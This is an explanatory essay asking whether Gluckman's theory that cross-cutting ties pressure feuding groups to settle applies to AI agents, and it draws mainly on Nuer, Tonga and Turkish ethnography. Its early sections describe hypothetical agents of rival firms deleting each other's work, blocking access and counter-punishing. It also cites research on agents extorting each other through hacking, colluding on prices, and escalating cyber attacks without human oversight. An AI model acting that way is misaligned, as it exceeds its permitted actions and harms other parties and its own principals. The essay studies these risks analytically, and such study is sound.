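# Gluckman's "peace in the feud": can overlapping ties stop retaliation among AI agents?

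## What a feud is, and why the question arises for AI agents

"Peace in the feud" is the anthropologist Max Gluckman's 1955 argument about how people without courts or police keep their quarrels from going on forever. Gluckman argued that many people in such societies have obligations to both sides of a quarrel, because they were born into one side and have married into the other or live among its members, and that these people press for a settlement. A similar question now arises about AI agents, software systems that carry out long tasks for an owner with little supervision. Agents that work for different owners can interfere with each other, and an agent can retaliate when another harms it.

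Suppose a bank and an insurer share a code library, and each has an agent maintaining it. The bank's agent deletes a function that slows down payments. The insurer's agent, which wrote the function and depends on it, restores it and deletes the bank's last week of changes. The bank's agent reports this to the site that hosts the code, and the insurer's agent then blocks the bank's agent from a test server. A third agent, working for a payroll company, fetches account data from the bank and runs its tests on the insurer's server, so it loses something whenever either of the others retaliates. It might calm them by carrying an offer from one to the other or by declining to work with whichever retaliates next. It might also be drawn into the quarrel, for example if the bank's agent refuses to give it more data unless it stops working with the insurer.

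Gluckman's argument gives a reason to expect overlapping ties to curb retaliation, at least among people. Whether this applies to AI agents depends a good deal on what a feud is and on what people with ties to both sides stand to lose.

### Gluckman and the 1955 paper

Gluckman (1911–1975) came from Johannesburg and studied anthropology, logic and law there before taking a doctorate at Oxford, according to *Professor Max Gluckman*, an obituary by his Manchester colleague P. T. W. Baxter. He worked at the Rhodes-Livingstone Institute, a research centre in what is now Zambia, from 1939 to 1947, and held the chair of social anthropology at Manchester from 1949 to 1971. His colleagues and students there became known as the Manchester School. Hugh Macmillan's *Max Gluckman* connects Gluckman's lifelong interest in conflict with his desire to know how a society as divided as South Africa kept functioning.

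"The Peace in the Feud" began as one of six radio talks on African anthropology that Gluckman gave on the BBC's Third Programme. The journal *Past and Present* published it in 1955, and it has since come out in Russian as Gluckman (2011), *Мир в междоусобном противостоянии*. The fifth talk, Gluckman's *The Licence of Ritual* (1955), dealt with ceremonies in which people of low rank pretend to be kings. The talks soon became a book, *Custom and Conflict in Africa*. Joel Richmans, a sociologist who first met the subject through the talks, recalled forty years later that the book printed them as broadcast, so Gluckman did not have to define key terms such as "conflict" and "cohesion".

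Gluckman relied on the fieldwork of E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who had written two books about the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of southern Sudan. He acknowledged that he was using the books for a purpose Evans-Pritchard had not had in mind. Evans-Pritchard stressed that marriage and residence tie groups of kin to one another, while Gluckman stressed that the same ties divide each group from within, so that some of its members want peace when the rest want revenge.

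In *Social Conflicts*, a friendly review of the book for the *New Zealand Listener*, Francis West (1957) was already questioning how widely such an argument applies. He noted that Gluckman assumed "the psychic unity of mankind" when likening European conflicts to African ones, and asked why similar conflicts had produced such different results on the two continents. The assumption is at least reasonable for two human societies, but anyone extending it to software would have to argue for it from scratch.

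### Feud, war, revenge and law

Anthropologists use "feud" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it can mean any long quarrel. Leopold Pospisil's encyclopedia entry *Feud* gives the usual definition, which requires at least three acts of violence: an injury, revenge for the injury, and revenge for the revenge. Long periods of relative peace may separate these acts. If the injured side retaliates once and the other side accepts that as final, Pospisil calls the retaliation "self-redress", not a feud.

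The violence also follows rules that both sides know. Among the Nuba, hill people in Sudan, avengers could kill only someone of the same sex as the first victim and about the same age. A side that killed more than its due had to hand over a living person, whom the injured clan adopted. Elsewhere the usual compensation was bloodwealth, a payment, often in cattle, to the victim's kin.

According to Pospisil, two feuding groups belong to a larger political whole, even if its only authority is a go-between with very limited power, whereas two groups at war have no such authority above them. He had seen this contrast among the Kapauku Papuans of New Guinea, whose lineages joined in confederacies for defence. Men of the same confederacy fought each other with sticks, and usually nobody died, but fights between confederacies brought slaughter, rape and burning houses.

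When a court punishes someone, a person with authority over both parties decides who was in the wrong, and both comply, willingly or not. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski had nevertheless described organised fighting between groups of one people as a legal mechanism. Pospisil disagreed, because feuding parties ignore or defy whoever might judge them. In practice, punishment and feud can be hard to tell apart. Another anthropologist, E. Adamson Hoebel, proposed that if the killer's kin customarily accept the avengers' act as just and don't kill in return, they already have law. By that test, whether the second killing was a punishment or a move in a feud depends on what the killer's kin do next.

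Gluckman's argument doesn't need Pospisil's political condition, but it does need the rules. Here, a feud is a series of retaliations between two groups that recognise common rules for taking revenge and for settling. Without the groups and the rules, it is only a *retaliation cycle*, a series of harmful acts, each done in response to the one before. Two neighbours who take turns blocking each other's driveway are in a retaliation cycle. So are the bank's agent and the insurer's agent, since the definition doesn't require anger or a sense of honour. They are not in a feud, because they have no agreed way of stopping.

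Gluckman explained why feuds settle among people who already knew what a settlement would look like and roughly what it would cost. His explanation may not apply to parties who retaliate but have no established way to settle.

### Groups and the ties between them

A *vengeance group* consists of the people who must avenge a member and who are liable for what a member does. Three brothers and their cousins form one if the death of any of them obliges the others to act. Among the Nuer, the group consists of agnates (kin through the male line). Affines (relatives by marriage) normally belong to another vengeance group.

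*Collective liability* is the rule that any member of a group may be held responsible for what one member did. A killer's cousin may be killed in retaliation, even if the cousin was away at market that day. The rule seems cruel, but it gives the cousin a strong interest in how the quarrel ends and a reason to put pressure on the would-be killer beforehand.

A *cross-cutting tie* is a valued relation, such as marriage, residence or trade, that links members of groups opposed on another ground. A man has one if his wife comes from the family that his brothers are fighting. The relation must be valued because a marriage he could replace tomorrow without loss would give him no reason to restrain his brothers and would give his wife's family no leverage over him.

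Social scientists often draw such situations as a *signed network*, in which each friendly tie is marked with a plus and each hostile tie with a minus. In a village, two households that lend each other tools get a plus, and two that are in dispute over a field get a minus. The husband in the last example has a plus with both his brothers and his wife's family, who have a minus between them. The three form a *divided-loyalty triad*, in which one party is friendly with two who are enemies. The payroll company's agent is in the same position between the bank's agent and the insurer's. Gluckman expected people in this position to make peace, whereas structural balance theory, from social psychology, predicts that the arrangement will not last. The signs alone are not enough to decide between these predictions, because they leave out how much each party would lose if a tie broke.

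### AI agents, their principals, and how one punishes another

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, now usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. In an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva emphasize agents' independence. A user gives the agent a general goal, and the agent plans how to reach it and deals with online services and other agents for long periods without human intervention. Because the same input does not always produce the same output, it is hard to predict what an agent will do when another one obstructs it.

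Several agents may be copies of one model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that software is easy to duplicate and that developers can spread the vast cost of training a model over millions of copies. The bank's agent and the insurer's agent could therefore be the same model with different instructions. This has no close parallel in human feuding, and it leaves unclear who an agent's "kin" would be, if it has any. The kin of the bank's agent might be the other copies of the model, or the other agents that the bank uses.

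The two agents do differ in their *principal*, the person or organisation an agent acts for. When one principal runs several agents on a joint task, the agents normally share a goal and obstruct each other only by mistake. Agents with different principals take on any rivalry between those principals. Better-behaved agents would therefore not remove the problem. Hammond and colleagues stress that conflict can break out even when each agent is faithful to its own principal, if the principals want different things.

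These agents have no bodies to injure, so they punish each other in other ways. The simplest is refusing to deal, as when a purchasing agent stops asking a supplier's agent for quotes. It needs nobody's permission to do this, but it loses whatever the quotes were worth. Two agents that share a file, a calendar or code can undo each other's work, as the insurer's agent did when it removed the bank's changes. An agent can also report another to the platform they both use or to the other's principal, who may correct the offending agent or switch it off. Reporting is the closest of these to going to court, because it gives the decision to somebody with power over the offender.

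The remaining form is blocking access, for example by withdrawing a password or refusing connections to a server. Hammond and colleagues describe a harsher version, in which one system extorts something from another by hacking it, or threatening to hack it, to limit its resources or ability to operate. They also describe retaliation through shared resources, where an agent that sees another taking too much starts taking more itself.

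Most of these acts can also be innocent. An agent may undo a change because the change broke a test, or stop buying from a supplier because the price went up. The affected agent may be unable to tell such acts from revenge, so a retaliation cycle can begin without anyone having meant to punish anyone. Reporting can also provoke *counter-punishment*, which is punishing someone for having punished. The insurer's agent did this if it closed the test server because the bank's agent had reported it.

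### Why researchers study conflict between agents

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of systems with many agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

Retaliation is a kind of conflict, which the report defines broadly. When the parties' interests partly overlap, a conflict is any outcome for which some alternative would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. Economists say such an outcome is off the Pareto frontier. By this definition, wars and lawsuits are conflicts, and so is the emptying of a shared fishing ground, even if nobody retaliates. The bank and the insurer are also in conflict, assuming their agents could have kept the function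 and made it faster.

The case for studying this in 2025 rested partly on the expectation that groups of advanced agents, "still relatively rare" according to a report by Hammond and colleagues, would spread. They expected this because agents that act without a human in the loop give their owners a competitive advantage. They warned that delegation to agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict, and objected that developers were testing systems in isolation when those systems would soon interact. One risk factor they listed bears directly on third parties: small changes in how agents are connected can greatly change the behaviour of the whole group.

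SIPRI's essay gives a military example in which two states deploy agents for cyber attack and cyber defence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get through sooner, while the defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than staying passive. Without human oversight and some procedure for managing escalation, the two could enter a spiral of attacks with consequences well beyond the computer networks. The essay adds that testing for such spirals requires agents from different laboratories in the same trial, and that no framework existed under which the laboratories could run one.

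Hammond and colleagues also say that AI systems might help resolve conflicts by searching through more possible settlements than people can, monitoring whether the parties keep to an agreement, or acting as mediators. Somebody could build and appoint a system to mediate, whereas Gluckman's peacemakers needed no appointment because they already had relatives or neighbours on the other side.

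## Gluckman's argument: divided loyalties press both sides to settle

A Nuer man usually had relatives or neighbours among the people he might one day have to fight. These ties came from how the Nuer herded cattle, married and moved house, not from any plan to keep the peace. Gluckman worked out how they affected revenge, using facts from *The Nuer* (Evans-Pritchard, 1940), which was based on about a year of fieldwork.

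### Cattle, kin and neighbours

The Nuer lived on a clay plain that flooded from June to December and was parched for the rest of the year. In the wet months their villages stood on ridges and knolls, five to twenty miles apart. As the land dried, they drove their cattle to the pools and riverbeds that still held water. Groups that had lived apart now shared a camp, and some had to cross other groups' land to reach one, which they could hardly do while at war with the people along the way.

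Food gave them another reason to stay on good terms. The Nuer were generally "on the verge of want" (Evans-Pritchard 1940, *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*) and faced famine every few years. Villagers ate in one another's homesteads so often that their food was close to a common stock. In the dry season many families tethered their cattle together and drove them to graze as one herd. Owners also often split their animals among several camps so that cattle plague in one would not ruin them.

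A man's first duty, however, was to his agnates. The smallest politically significant group of agnates, the minimal lineage, usually consisted of people descended through men only from an ancestor four or five generations back. If that ancestor had a brother, the descendants of both men formed a larger lineage, and lineages combined in this way up to the level of the clan. Who counted as an ally depended on who the enemy was. Two small lineages could quarrel with each other and still fight together against the descendants of a more distant cousin. Villages and districts took sides in much the same way, because the Nuer identified each one with a lineage of the tribe's leading clan. If these had been the only loyalties, one killing could have set half a tribe against the other half.

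Agnates did not all live together, though. Some men moved away after a quarrel at home, or went to live with a rich uncle on their mother's side. A widow might move in with a man in a distant village and raise her sons there, although they still belonged to her dead husband's lineage. This mattered in a fight because the duty of revenge fell on agnates, but the villagers did the fighting. Gluckman pointed out that if a man had settled away from his agnates, his village could expect him to fight against them.

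Marriage divided agnates further. A man could not marry a woman of his own clan, or any woman he could trace as a relative within six generations. Since almost everyone in a village was related somehow, most men had to look for wives in the villages nearby. The groom collected some forty cattle from his relatives and gave them to the bride's. He then had reasons his brothers lacked to stay on good terms with his wife's family. If he fell out with them, she could make his life at home unpleasant. Her brother, as the children's maternal uncle, was also supposed to help them in a crisis. The Nuer dreaded such an uncle's curse, which they believed could spoil a nephew's cattle, crops and fishing and keep him from fathering sons. The man's brothers had usually married into other families, so even a small lineage had friends in several places, and hardly any two of its members had the same ones.

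### One killing, followed through

Suppose a man spears and kills someone from a village a few miles away in a quarrel over grazing. The dead man's close agnates (relatives through the male line) must avenge him and would be ashamed not to try. They may kill the killer or any of his close agnates, but not the sons of his mother's brother, because those men belong to another lineage.

The killer runs at once to a leopard-skin chief, a ritual expert who wears a leopard skin across his shoulders and has, in Nuer belief, a sacred link with the earth. He has no political authority, so "chief" is misleading, but Evans-Pritchard kept the word for lack of a better one. In many areas the chief does not belong to the leading clan, which makes it easier for him to mediate between its branches. He cuts the killer's arm to let out the dead man's blood, which the Nuer believe has entered it. The killer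 may not eat or drink until this is done. He then stays as the chief's guest. Nobody may shed blood in the chief's homestead, so the avengers watch from outside. They will spear the killer if he gives them a chance, but they don't try very hard to get one.

Suppose the killer has a brother who married into the dead man's village and settled there. The avengers can reach him easily, and he is a legitimate target. He can run home, but he would leave behind his garden, his grazing and the help of his wife's family. He would much rather his agnates offered cattle. A cousin of the dead man who lives in the killer's village has good reason to want his own agnates to accept the cattle. If they take a life instead, he must either leave or go on living among people who are mourning one of their own. Evans-Pritchard had not reported that the danger to an emigrant moved his relatives to settle, and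 Gluckman said that he was assuming it.

People with no part in the quarrel suffered too. Until it was settled, the two sets of kin could not eat or drink together or use the same dishes, even in a third person's house. The Nuer believed that anyone who broke this rule would die. Because a man normally ate all over his village, the ban soon affected everyone there. It seems that sometimes even a husband and wife could not share a meal.

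Some weeks later, when the dead man's family has held the mortuary ceremony and tempers have cooled a little, the chief begins to negotiate. He first finds out how many cattle the killer's people own and whether they will pay. Then he asks the dead man's kin to accept, and they refuse, because honour requires it. Distant relatives in the male line, and relatives through women, urge them to give way. These relatives will receive none of the cattle, so they have no need to look proud. Finally, the chief may threaten a curse. He rubs ashes on the back of an ox, tells the family that many of them will die if they insist on revenge, and raises his spear to kill the animal. One of the family then catches his arm and says they will take the cattle. Evans-Pritchard compared the process to "a game in which everybody knows the rules". The family wanted the threat because it let them say they had given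 in to the chief and not to their enemies.

The bloodwealth was in theory forty to fifty cattle, about as many as a man gave for a wife. The dead man's family used part of it to marry a wife to his name, so that he would have heirs. The killer's side rarely handed over all the cattle at once. When about twenty had arrived, the chief held the rites of atonement, and after that the killer's kin could go about with less fear of ambush, though the rest might remain unpaid for years. The chief received two animals, but he had to give one to a kinsman who assisted him and was expected to contribute a cow to the killer's payment, so he often gained nothing.

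Most of this is what Nuer told Evans-Pritchard. He never saw a chief utter a curse, and he attended talks between a chief and a dead man's family only once, in circumstances he called unusual. The account is probably a better guide to how the Nuer thought a feud should end than to how often feuds ended that way. It also supports Gluckman's argument slightly less than one might expect. The people Evans-Pritchard described as arguing for compromise were relatives with no share in the cattle. Some may well have had in-laws or neighbours on the other side, but he did not say that this was why they spoke up.

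### A killing among the Plateau Tonga

Gluckman took a case from Elizabeth Colson, who had worked among the Plateau Tonga of Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, and had a record of who pressed whom to settle. Her article, "Social Control and Vengeance in Plateau Tonga Society", appeared in the July 1953 issue of *Africa*. The Tonga, unlike the Nuer, belong to their mother's clan.

A man of a clan named after an antelope killed a man of the Lion clan. The British imprisoned the killer, but this did not satisfy the Lions, who broke off relations with all members of his clan living nearby. Each clan had men living in the other's villages. These men told Colson that in earlier times they would have fled home. Now the Lions were shunning those who lived among them. Women married to men of the other clan could no longer live with their husbands or cook for them, which upset the husbands.

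Then a child died whose mother came from the killer's clan and whose father was a Lion. A diviner said that the dead man's ghost had killed the child because nobody had paid bloodwealth. The mother began pressing her male relatives to settle. They sent an offer through in-laws who connected them with the Lions. The two sides made peace, and the killer's clan promised cattle.

Gluckman called this the purest case yet found in Africa of the threat of revenge at work. The settlement certainly came through the people his argument would predict, a woman with a husband on one side and brothers on the other, and in-laws who could carry an offer. But the threat of revenge may have had little to do with it. The killer was in a British prison, and the pressure Gluckman described came from broken households, shunned neighbours and fear of a ghost. The ties were also not enough by themselves. Couples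 were already living apart before the child died, but by Gluckman's account the mother began to press her relatives only after the diviner had spoken. People who didn't believe in such ghosts would have treated the same illness as a private misfortune, unrelated to the killing.

### The argument as six conditions

Gluckman drew two conclusions from this material. The broader one is that quarrels inside small groups help hold a whole society together over time, because the customs that set people against each other in one relationship give them allies in another. Richmans sums this up as "divide and cohere", a reworking of "divide and rule", and suggests that Gluckman may have been influenced by the German sociologist Georg Simmel. The second, narrower conclusion is that people with ties to both sides of a quarrel will press for a settlement, and often get it. This second conclusion is the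 one that matters for retaliation, and it could be true even if the first is not.

Gluckman never listed what the small conclusion depends on. It seems to need six conditions. The list and its numbering are this reference's own.

1. **Liability falls on a known group.** Everyone must know in advance who can be made to pay for a killing. The Nuer were exact about this. When the colonial government took hostages at a cattle camp to make people hand over two prophets, their main complaint to Evans-Pritchard was that the hostages came from the wrong lineages.

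2. **Some members of the group have ties to the other side.** Among the Nuer this followed from the marriage rules and from men's habit of moving house. The ties have to belong to particular people. If a whole lineage had the same friends, it would have no peace party inside it.

3. **Those ties are valuable and hard to replace.** A Nuer husband had given some forty cattle for his marriage, and his children had only one set of maternal uncles. Neighbours mattered because they shared food and pasture with him every year.

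4. **The people who hold the ties can influence their group.** A man who longs for peace but has no say at home changes nothing. The Tonga mother could press her brothers. Nuer relatives who would receive none of the cattle still had a recognised right to give their opinion.

5. **A recognised means of settlement exists.** The Nuer had the chief, a customary price and a way of giving in without disgrace. Without these, both families might want to stop and neither could afford to be the first to say so.

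6. **There is time for pressure to work before the next blow.** The chief's homestead provided this, because it kept the likeliest victim alive for weeks while the dead man's family mourned and relatives talked.

The fourth and sixth conditions rely most on inference from Gluckman's account. He described wives, uncles and neighbours exerting pressure but did not ask when a group would ignore them, and he treated the slow pace of Nuer revenge as part of the setting. He also thought that enough conflicting loyalties would bring a settlement, but did not say how many would be enough. None of the six conditions mentions cattle or marriage, so we can ask whether other quarrelling parties, including AI agents, meet them.

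Gluckman applied the argument to Anglo-Saxon England, where he doubted historians' accounts of endless private war between families. An Anglo-Saxon could claim compensation through all his relatives, on both his father's and his mother's side, as far as sixth cousins. Gluckman guessed that in a long-settled district, nearly everyone would be within that range of nearly everyone else. Some people would then belong to both the killer's group and the victim's, and would push for a fair settlement. Their loyalties would be more divided than those of a Nuer husband, who had in-laws on the other side but did not belong to it himself. This is only a guess, since Gluckman gave no counts of relatives or feuds.

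### Nearby feuds end sooner

The Nuer fought often. Evans-Pritchard rarely saw an older man without scars from a club or spear, and most fights broke out within a village or between neighbouring ones. Distance had much more effect on how a quarrel ended than on whether it started.

Men of one village fought with clubs, because a death by the spear might split the community. If somebody died, the killer's side often handed over a cow at once to show good faith. When a man wounded someone from a nearby village, the attacker's village sent the victim's people the spear to treat with magic and a sheep to sacrifice. If the victim then died, his family usually accepted compensation without much reluctance. Killings between larger groups of villages could start long feuds, though people generally tried to settle them. Unsettled feuds accumulated between the main divisions of a tribe. Two divisions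 of the Gaajok tribe had apparently killed so many of each other's people that they stopped paying bloodwealth. Between tribes, nobody offered or expected bloodwealth, and a killing meant war.

Gluckman's argument predicts this pattern, since marriages, shared camps and common meals all become rarer with distance. But Evans-Pritchard also gave a harsher explanation, that people paid compensation mainly because they feared violence from the injured man and his kin. This threat is also strongest at close range, where an avenger can easily find his target. Both explanations predict that neighbours settle and strangers do not, so the effect of distance can't show that divided loyalties caused the settlements. A test that could separate them would compare neighbours who had intermarried a great deal with neighbours who had not. The closest evidence in *The Nuer* favours Gluckman, but it is a remark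 that a feud was said to be unlikely between groups with many marriages between them, not a count of feuds.

Even a settled feud was not quite over. Close relatives of the killer and the victim avoided each other at dances for years, in case an accidental bump started a fight. When the dead man's family married a wife to his name, they prayed that she would bear a son to avenge him. They told his ghost that they had accepted cattle for now but would one day avenge him with the spear. A settlement was more likely to last among close neighbours, who could not avoid each other, while elsewhere paying bloodwealth led to a truce that might break down at any time.

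### What Gluckman did not claim

J. Y. Okamura read Gluckman as claiming that ties of kinship, marriage and community pull people in different directions, and that this hinders a dispute from spreading, especially at the local level. Okamura quoted a passage in which Gluckman wrote that having several loyalties weakens a man's attachment to each of them. This reading appears in *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, a published exchange with Maurice Glickman (not to be confused with Gluckman). Okamura was objecting to Glickman's 1971 article on debt among the Nuer, which had attributed to Gluckman the narrower hypothesis that conflict fell because agnates lived far apart.

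Okamura was right about this, and the difference matters in practice. Living apart can give a man valuable ties on the other side, but it can equally leave him with no friends in either place.

Okamura also corrected the idea that divided loyalties stop people from fighting at all. Gluckman had explicitly denied this, writing, "Feud is waged and vengeance taken when the parties live sufficiently far apart". He added that people also feud when their ties are too weak, and that hot tempers or a desire for prestige can start a fight even among close neighbours. He claimed that divided loyalties press people to settle, and he accepted that this pressure sometimes fails.

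Glickman held to his view in his reply, calling the claim that cross-cutting ties limit fighting an important but "as yet unsubstantiated hypothesis". He also questioned Gluckman's assumption that the bond between agnates was the strongest one a Nuer had, and that other ties pulled against it. Glickman thought descent through men was closer to a way of talking about who lived and herded together. If so, a man's loyalties were less divided than Gluckman supposed, because he would side with the people he lived among.

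Glickman's main point was that the Nuer fought mostly over bridewealth, the cattle that a husband's family still owed to his wife's. Okamura replied with Evans-Pritchard's list of other causes, from adultery and grazing rights to borrowing a dance ornament without asking. Even so, any account of cross-cutting ties has to deal with Glickman's observation that marriage gives a man both in-laws he does not want to fight and a debt to fight them about. The only quarrels over cattle ownership that Evans-Pritchard saw inside a village or camp were about obligations of kinship or marriage. They ended when one side gave way because of the relationship, so the tie that caused the quarrel also helped to end it. But these quarrels were between people who lived side by side. Debts between hostile villages could go unpaid until someone in the next generation found a chance to steal the cattle.

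Gluckman knew that his argument needed testing outside Nuer country, and he suggested testing it among the Bedouin of Cyrenaica, in what is now eastern Libya. The Bedouin could marry within their own vengeance group, so marriage did not necessarily give a man in-laws on the other side of a feud. The anthropologist Emrys Peters was already studying them.

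## How the argument fares in other feuding societies

The Bedouin of Cyrenaica said that what followed a killing depended on where the killer's group and the victim's group stood in the genealogy. Peters (1967), in *Some Structural Aspects of the Feud among the Camel-Herding Bedouin of Cyrenaica*, found that this held only if he left out the killings that the Bedouin treated as special cases. These were as frequent as the others, and custom dealt with them just as regularly. He concluded that the genealogy helped the Bedouin understand their own relationships but did not let an outsider predict events, and that anthropologists should stop basing their explanations on it.

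Gluckman's argument can still hold despite this finding. It depends on people knowing who will be held responsible for a killing, and if custom also covered the special cases, the Bedouin presumably knew what to expect in those too. But the finding makes the argument harder to test, because researchers often have little to go on except a people's rules of descent and marriage. They can't work out from a rule that men must marry outside their clan which men have in-laws among their enemies, or whether those men care about their in-laws.

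It is also hard to work out what causes what. If villages with many marriages between them do fight less, the marriages may be keeping the peace, as Gluckman thought. But the marriages and the peace may both depend on where men live. Brothers who scatter when they marry acquire neighbours in other families, and they can't gather a fighting force as quickly as brothers who stay together all their lives. Or the peace may have come first, since few parents want to send a daughter to live among people who are killing their relatives.

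### A Turkish village with feuds next door

Stirling (1965), in *Turkish Village*, described two villages in central Turkey where he lived around 1950. In the smaller one, Sakaltutan, with about 640 people, men fought or attacked each other with knives or guns at least six times between 1948 and 1955, wounding five people and killing one. Every serious long-term hostility he knew of was between lineages of the same village. This is the reverse of what Evans-Pritchard reported about the Nuer, who settled quickly with their neighbours and let distant feuds run on.

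Two lineages that had quarrelled were *küs*, meaning they formally refused to speak. A single visit could end a minor quarrel, and people with ties to both sides sometimes tried to arrange one. After a killing or an insult to a woman, however, villagers held that only revenge would do, and that it might still come fifty years later. Stirling asked repeatedly and was astonished to find no system of compensation and no recognised go-between. In the larger village, Elbashï, a boy had shot his cousin dead, apparently by accident, while they were playing with a rifle. The two were related through both the dead boy's mother and the male line, but his family refused to make peace, and the killer's father moved into a cave in another part of the village to avoid vengeance.

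Gluckman and Colson had argued, partly on economic grounds, that people who depend on each other every day for food settle because they cannot sustain a feud. Stirling doubted this. Each Turkish household kept its staple foods behind stone walls and locked doors, and could look after its own animals for a while. Two lineages at feud could even send their animals out with the same village herdsman without having to deal with each other. There was also a state, however remote, with police and courts, and the villagers' political order did not depend on their getting along. He wrote that feuds were "exceedingly unpleasant to live with" but did not make life impossible.

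A defender of Gluckman could make several replies. If enemies could eat without each other's help, they had little to lose by breaking their ties. The villagers had no bloodwealth, so nobody could press for a payment that both sides would recognise as enough. Collective liability was also weaker in practice than people claimed. In the four planned attacks that Stirling recorded, the victim was always one of the people in the original dispute, although people said that any close agnate of an offender was a fair target. A cousin therefore had little to fear and less reason to restrain anybody. And the few men who moved to their wives' villages seem to have replaced their duties to their agnates with similar duties to their wives' kin, rather than holding both.

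One quarrel in Sakaltutan is a counterexample that is harder to dismiss. Two lineages, V and M, were not speaking, and men of V never entered either of M's guest rooms, the heated rooms where men spent winter evenings. A third lineage, K, was friendly with both. The wife of an M household head came from K, and in the autumn men of K sat in his guest room and also in V's. When K opened its own room in January, men of both V and M came to it. Gluckman expected people in K's position to make peace. Some time after Stirling's stay, however, a young man of V insulted a woman married to a man of M, and her husband's kinsmen came to the house at night and shot the offender in the jaw.

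Perhaps K had too little influence, since the owner of its guest room ranked lowest of all the men who kept one and the village leaders never went there. That reply is reasonable, but defenders of the argument can nearly always make one like it, because few groups have rich, respected friends on both sides, a fixed price for a death and several quiet weeks in which to talk. If defenders may look for the missing condition only after the peace has failed, no feud could count against the argument. In a fair test, researchers would record the ties and the standing of the people who hold them before finding out how their quarrels ended.

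The hostility between V and M later led to a death, caused by a villager who was trying to prevent one. Durdu, of V, argued in public with a man of M, then fetched a gun and stood outside the man's house, daring him to come out. A villager from another lineage, T, who was related to M by marriage, urged Durdu to stop. Durdu turned the gun on him but failed to release the safety catch, and the villager drew his own gun and shot Durdu dead. The next day Durdu's daughter beat up the mother of the man who had stayed indoors, and the woman died two weeks later.

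The peacemaker's lineage also had slight links with V. One of its men had gone to V's guest room to play cards, and another time to ask an old man's advice about his water buffaloes' constipation. Turkish villagers thought everyone had a duty to step in when a fight started, and they did so at considerable risk. But Stirling thought this rarely did more than separate the fighters, and the lineages still weren't speaking afterwards. Gluckman had in mind a slower kind of pressure, in which relatives argue with their own side over weeks.

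Some feuds did die out, either after years without an incident or when a new quarrel made old enemies into allies. Sometimes the killer's side gave a woman in marriage to the victim's lineage, to bear heirs in the dead man's place and to seal an alliance. Stirling was also sure that people remembered the old wrongs that fitted their present hostilities and forgot those that got in the way of present alliances. In these cases the tie came at the end of the feud or after it, so a later visitor to the village who counted marriages might easily conclude, mistakenly, that they had prevented the fighting.

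### Brothers who live together

A dispute over a doorway in Elbashï shows why residence might matter more than marriage. A man named Melik made a window in a wall overlooking his neighbour Hasan's land, then turned it into a door. Hasan objected without success, then gathered about a dozen young agnates, who surrounded Melik's house. Melik and his three grown sons drove them off with gunfire. Some days later Hasan shot the eldest son in the back. The son recovered, and the door was blocked up. Hasan could raise a dozen men for a quarrel over a door because his relatives lived close by and were on good terms with him. Melik had fallen out with his own lineage years before, and none of its members came to help him.

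Anthropologists use the term "fraternal interest group" for related men, like Hasan's relatives, who live near each other and defend common interests. Keith and Charlotte Otterbein reported in 1965 that feuding is most likely where descent runs through men, couples live with the husband's kin, and people must marry outside their own group. This is a serious problem for Gluckman, because that marriage rule gives every man in-laws in other groups. If having in-laws were enough to prevent feuds, these societies should be among the calmer ones. Gluckman could answer that the women have the divided loyalties in such a society, since they move to live with their husbands' kin, and that the men who decide on revenge may not listen to them.

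H. U. E. Thoden van Velzen and W. van Wetering had reached similar results in 1960, when they compared societies without social classes. *Political and Psychological Correlates of Conflict Management* (Koch and Sodergren, 1976) summarises their findings. Where descent and residence both followed the male line, people tended to handle conflicts by direct confrontation, often violently. Where husbands moved in with their wives' kin, people tended to settle conflicts peacefully, even without a government. Thoden van Velzen and van Wetering attributed the difference to the cross-cutting interests that arise when a man's relatives live in one place and his household in another.

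The explanation based on residence is partly Gluckman's own. When brothers scatter at marriage, each lives among people his kin may one day want to fight, so he has a reason to object to the fighting. But scattered brothers are also slow to assemble, which could reduce fighting even if none of them argued for peace. The two explanations are difficult to separate because moving away at marriage produces both effects.

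Koch and Sodergren, with Susan Campbell, collected data that help a little. They began with a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies and dropped those that had lost their independence or were poorly documented, which left 50. For each society, two people separately read a summary of how members of a typical community dealt with disputes. The summaries left out the society's name and its politics, and the readers agreed in more than nine cases out of ten. The table shows how many societies had parties who usually dealt with a dispute themselves, by force or negotiation, and how many had parties who usually went to a mediator or judge.

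| Where married couples live | Is there a political authority above the community? | Parties deal with it themselves | Mediator or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the husband's kin | No | 10 | 1 |
| With the husband's kin | Yes | 2 | 11 |
| With the wife's kin | No | 2 | 5 |
| With the wife's kin | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Other arrangements | No | 4 | 3 |
| Other arrangements | Yes | 2 | 4 |

Where couples lived made no significant difference on its own, but it did matter in communities with no higher authority. Only one of the eleven such communities in which couples lived with the husband's kin usually turned to a third party, compared with five of the seven in which they lived with the wife's. This slightly favours Gluckman's argument over the idea that scattered brothers are just slow to assemble. Slowness might prevent a battle, but it would not by itself lead people to turn to a third party.

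Seven communities are very few, however, and the study's categories fit Gluckman's argument badly. In a few of the societies in the "themselves" column, the whole community pressed the parties to settle, which is close to what he described. The study also covered disputes within communities, but many feuds are between them. Strong local government was associated with third-party settlement almost regardless of the ties. Among the societies where couples lived with the husband's kin, eleven of the thirteen with weak local government left disputes to the parties, compared with one of the eleven with strong local government.

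### Does intermarriage reduce fighting?

Grueter and White (2014), in *On the emergence of large-scale human social integration*, tested the role of marriage directly, using the same standard sample. They used ratings of "internal war", meaning fighting between communities of one society, for 152 societies, on a scale from 1 (rare or absent) to 17 (almost constant). They expected internal war to be less common where people more often married outside their local community, where communities traded for food, where couples lived with the husband's kin, and where the society fought more wars against outsiders. Their method also allowed for similarities between neighbouring peoples and between peoples with related languages, which are not independent cases.

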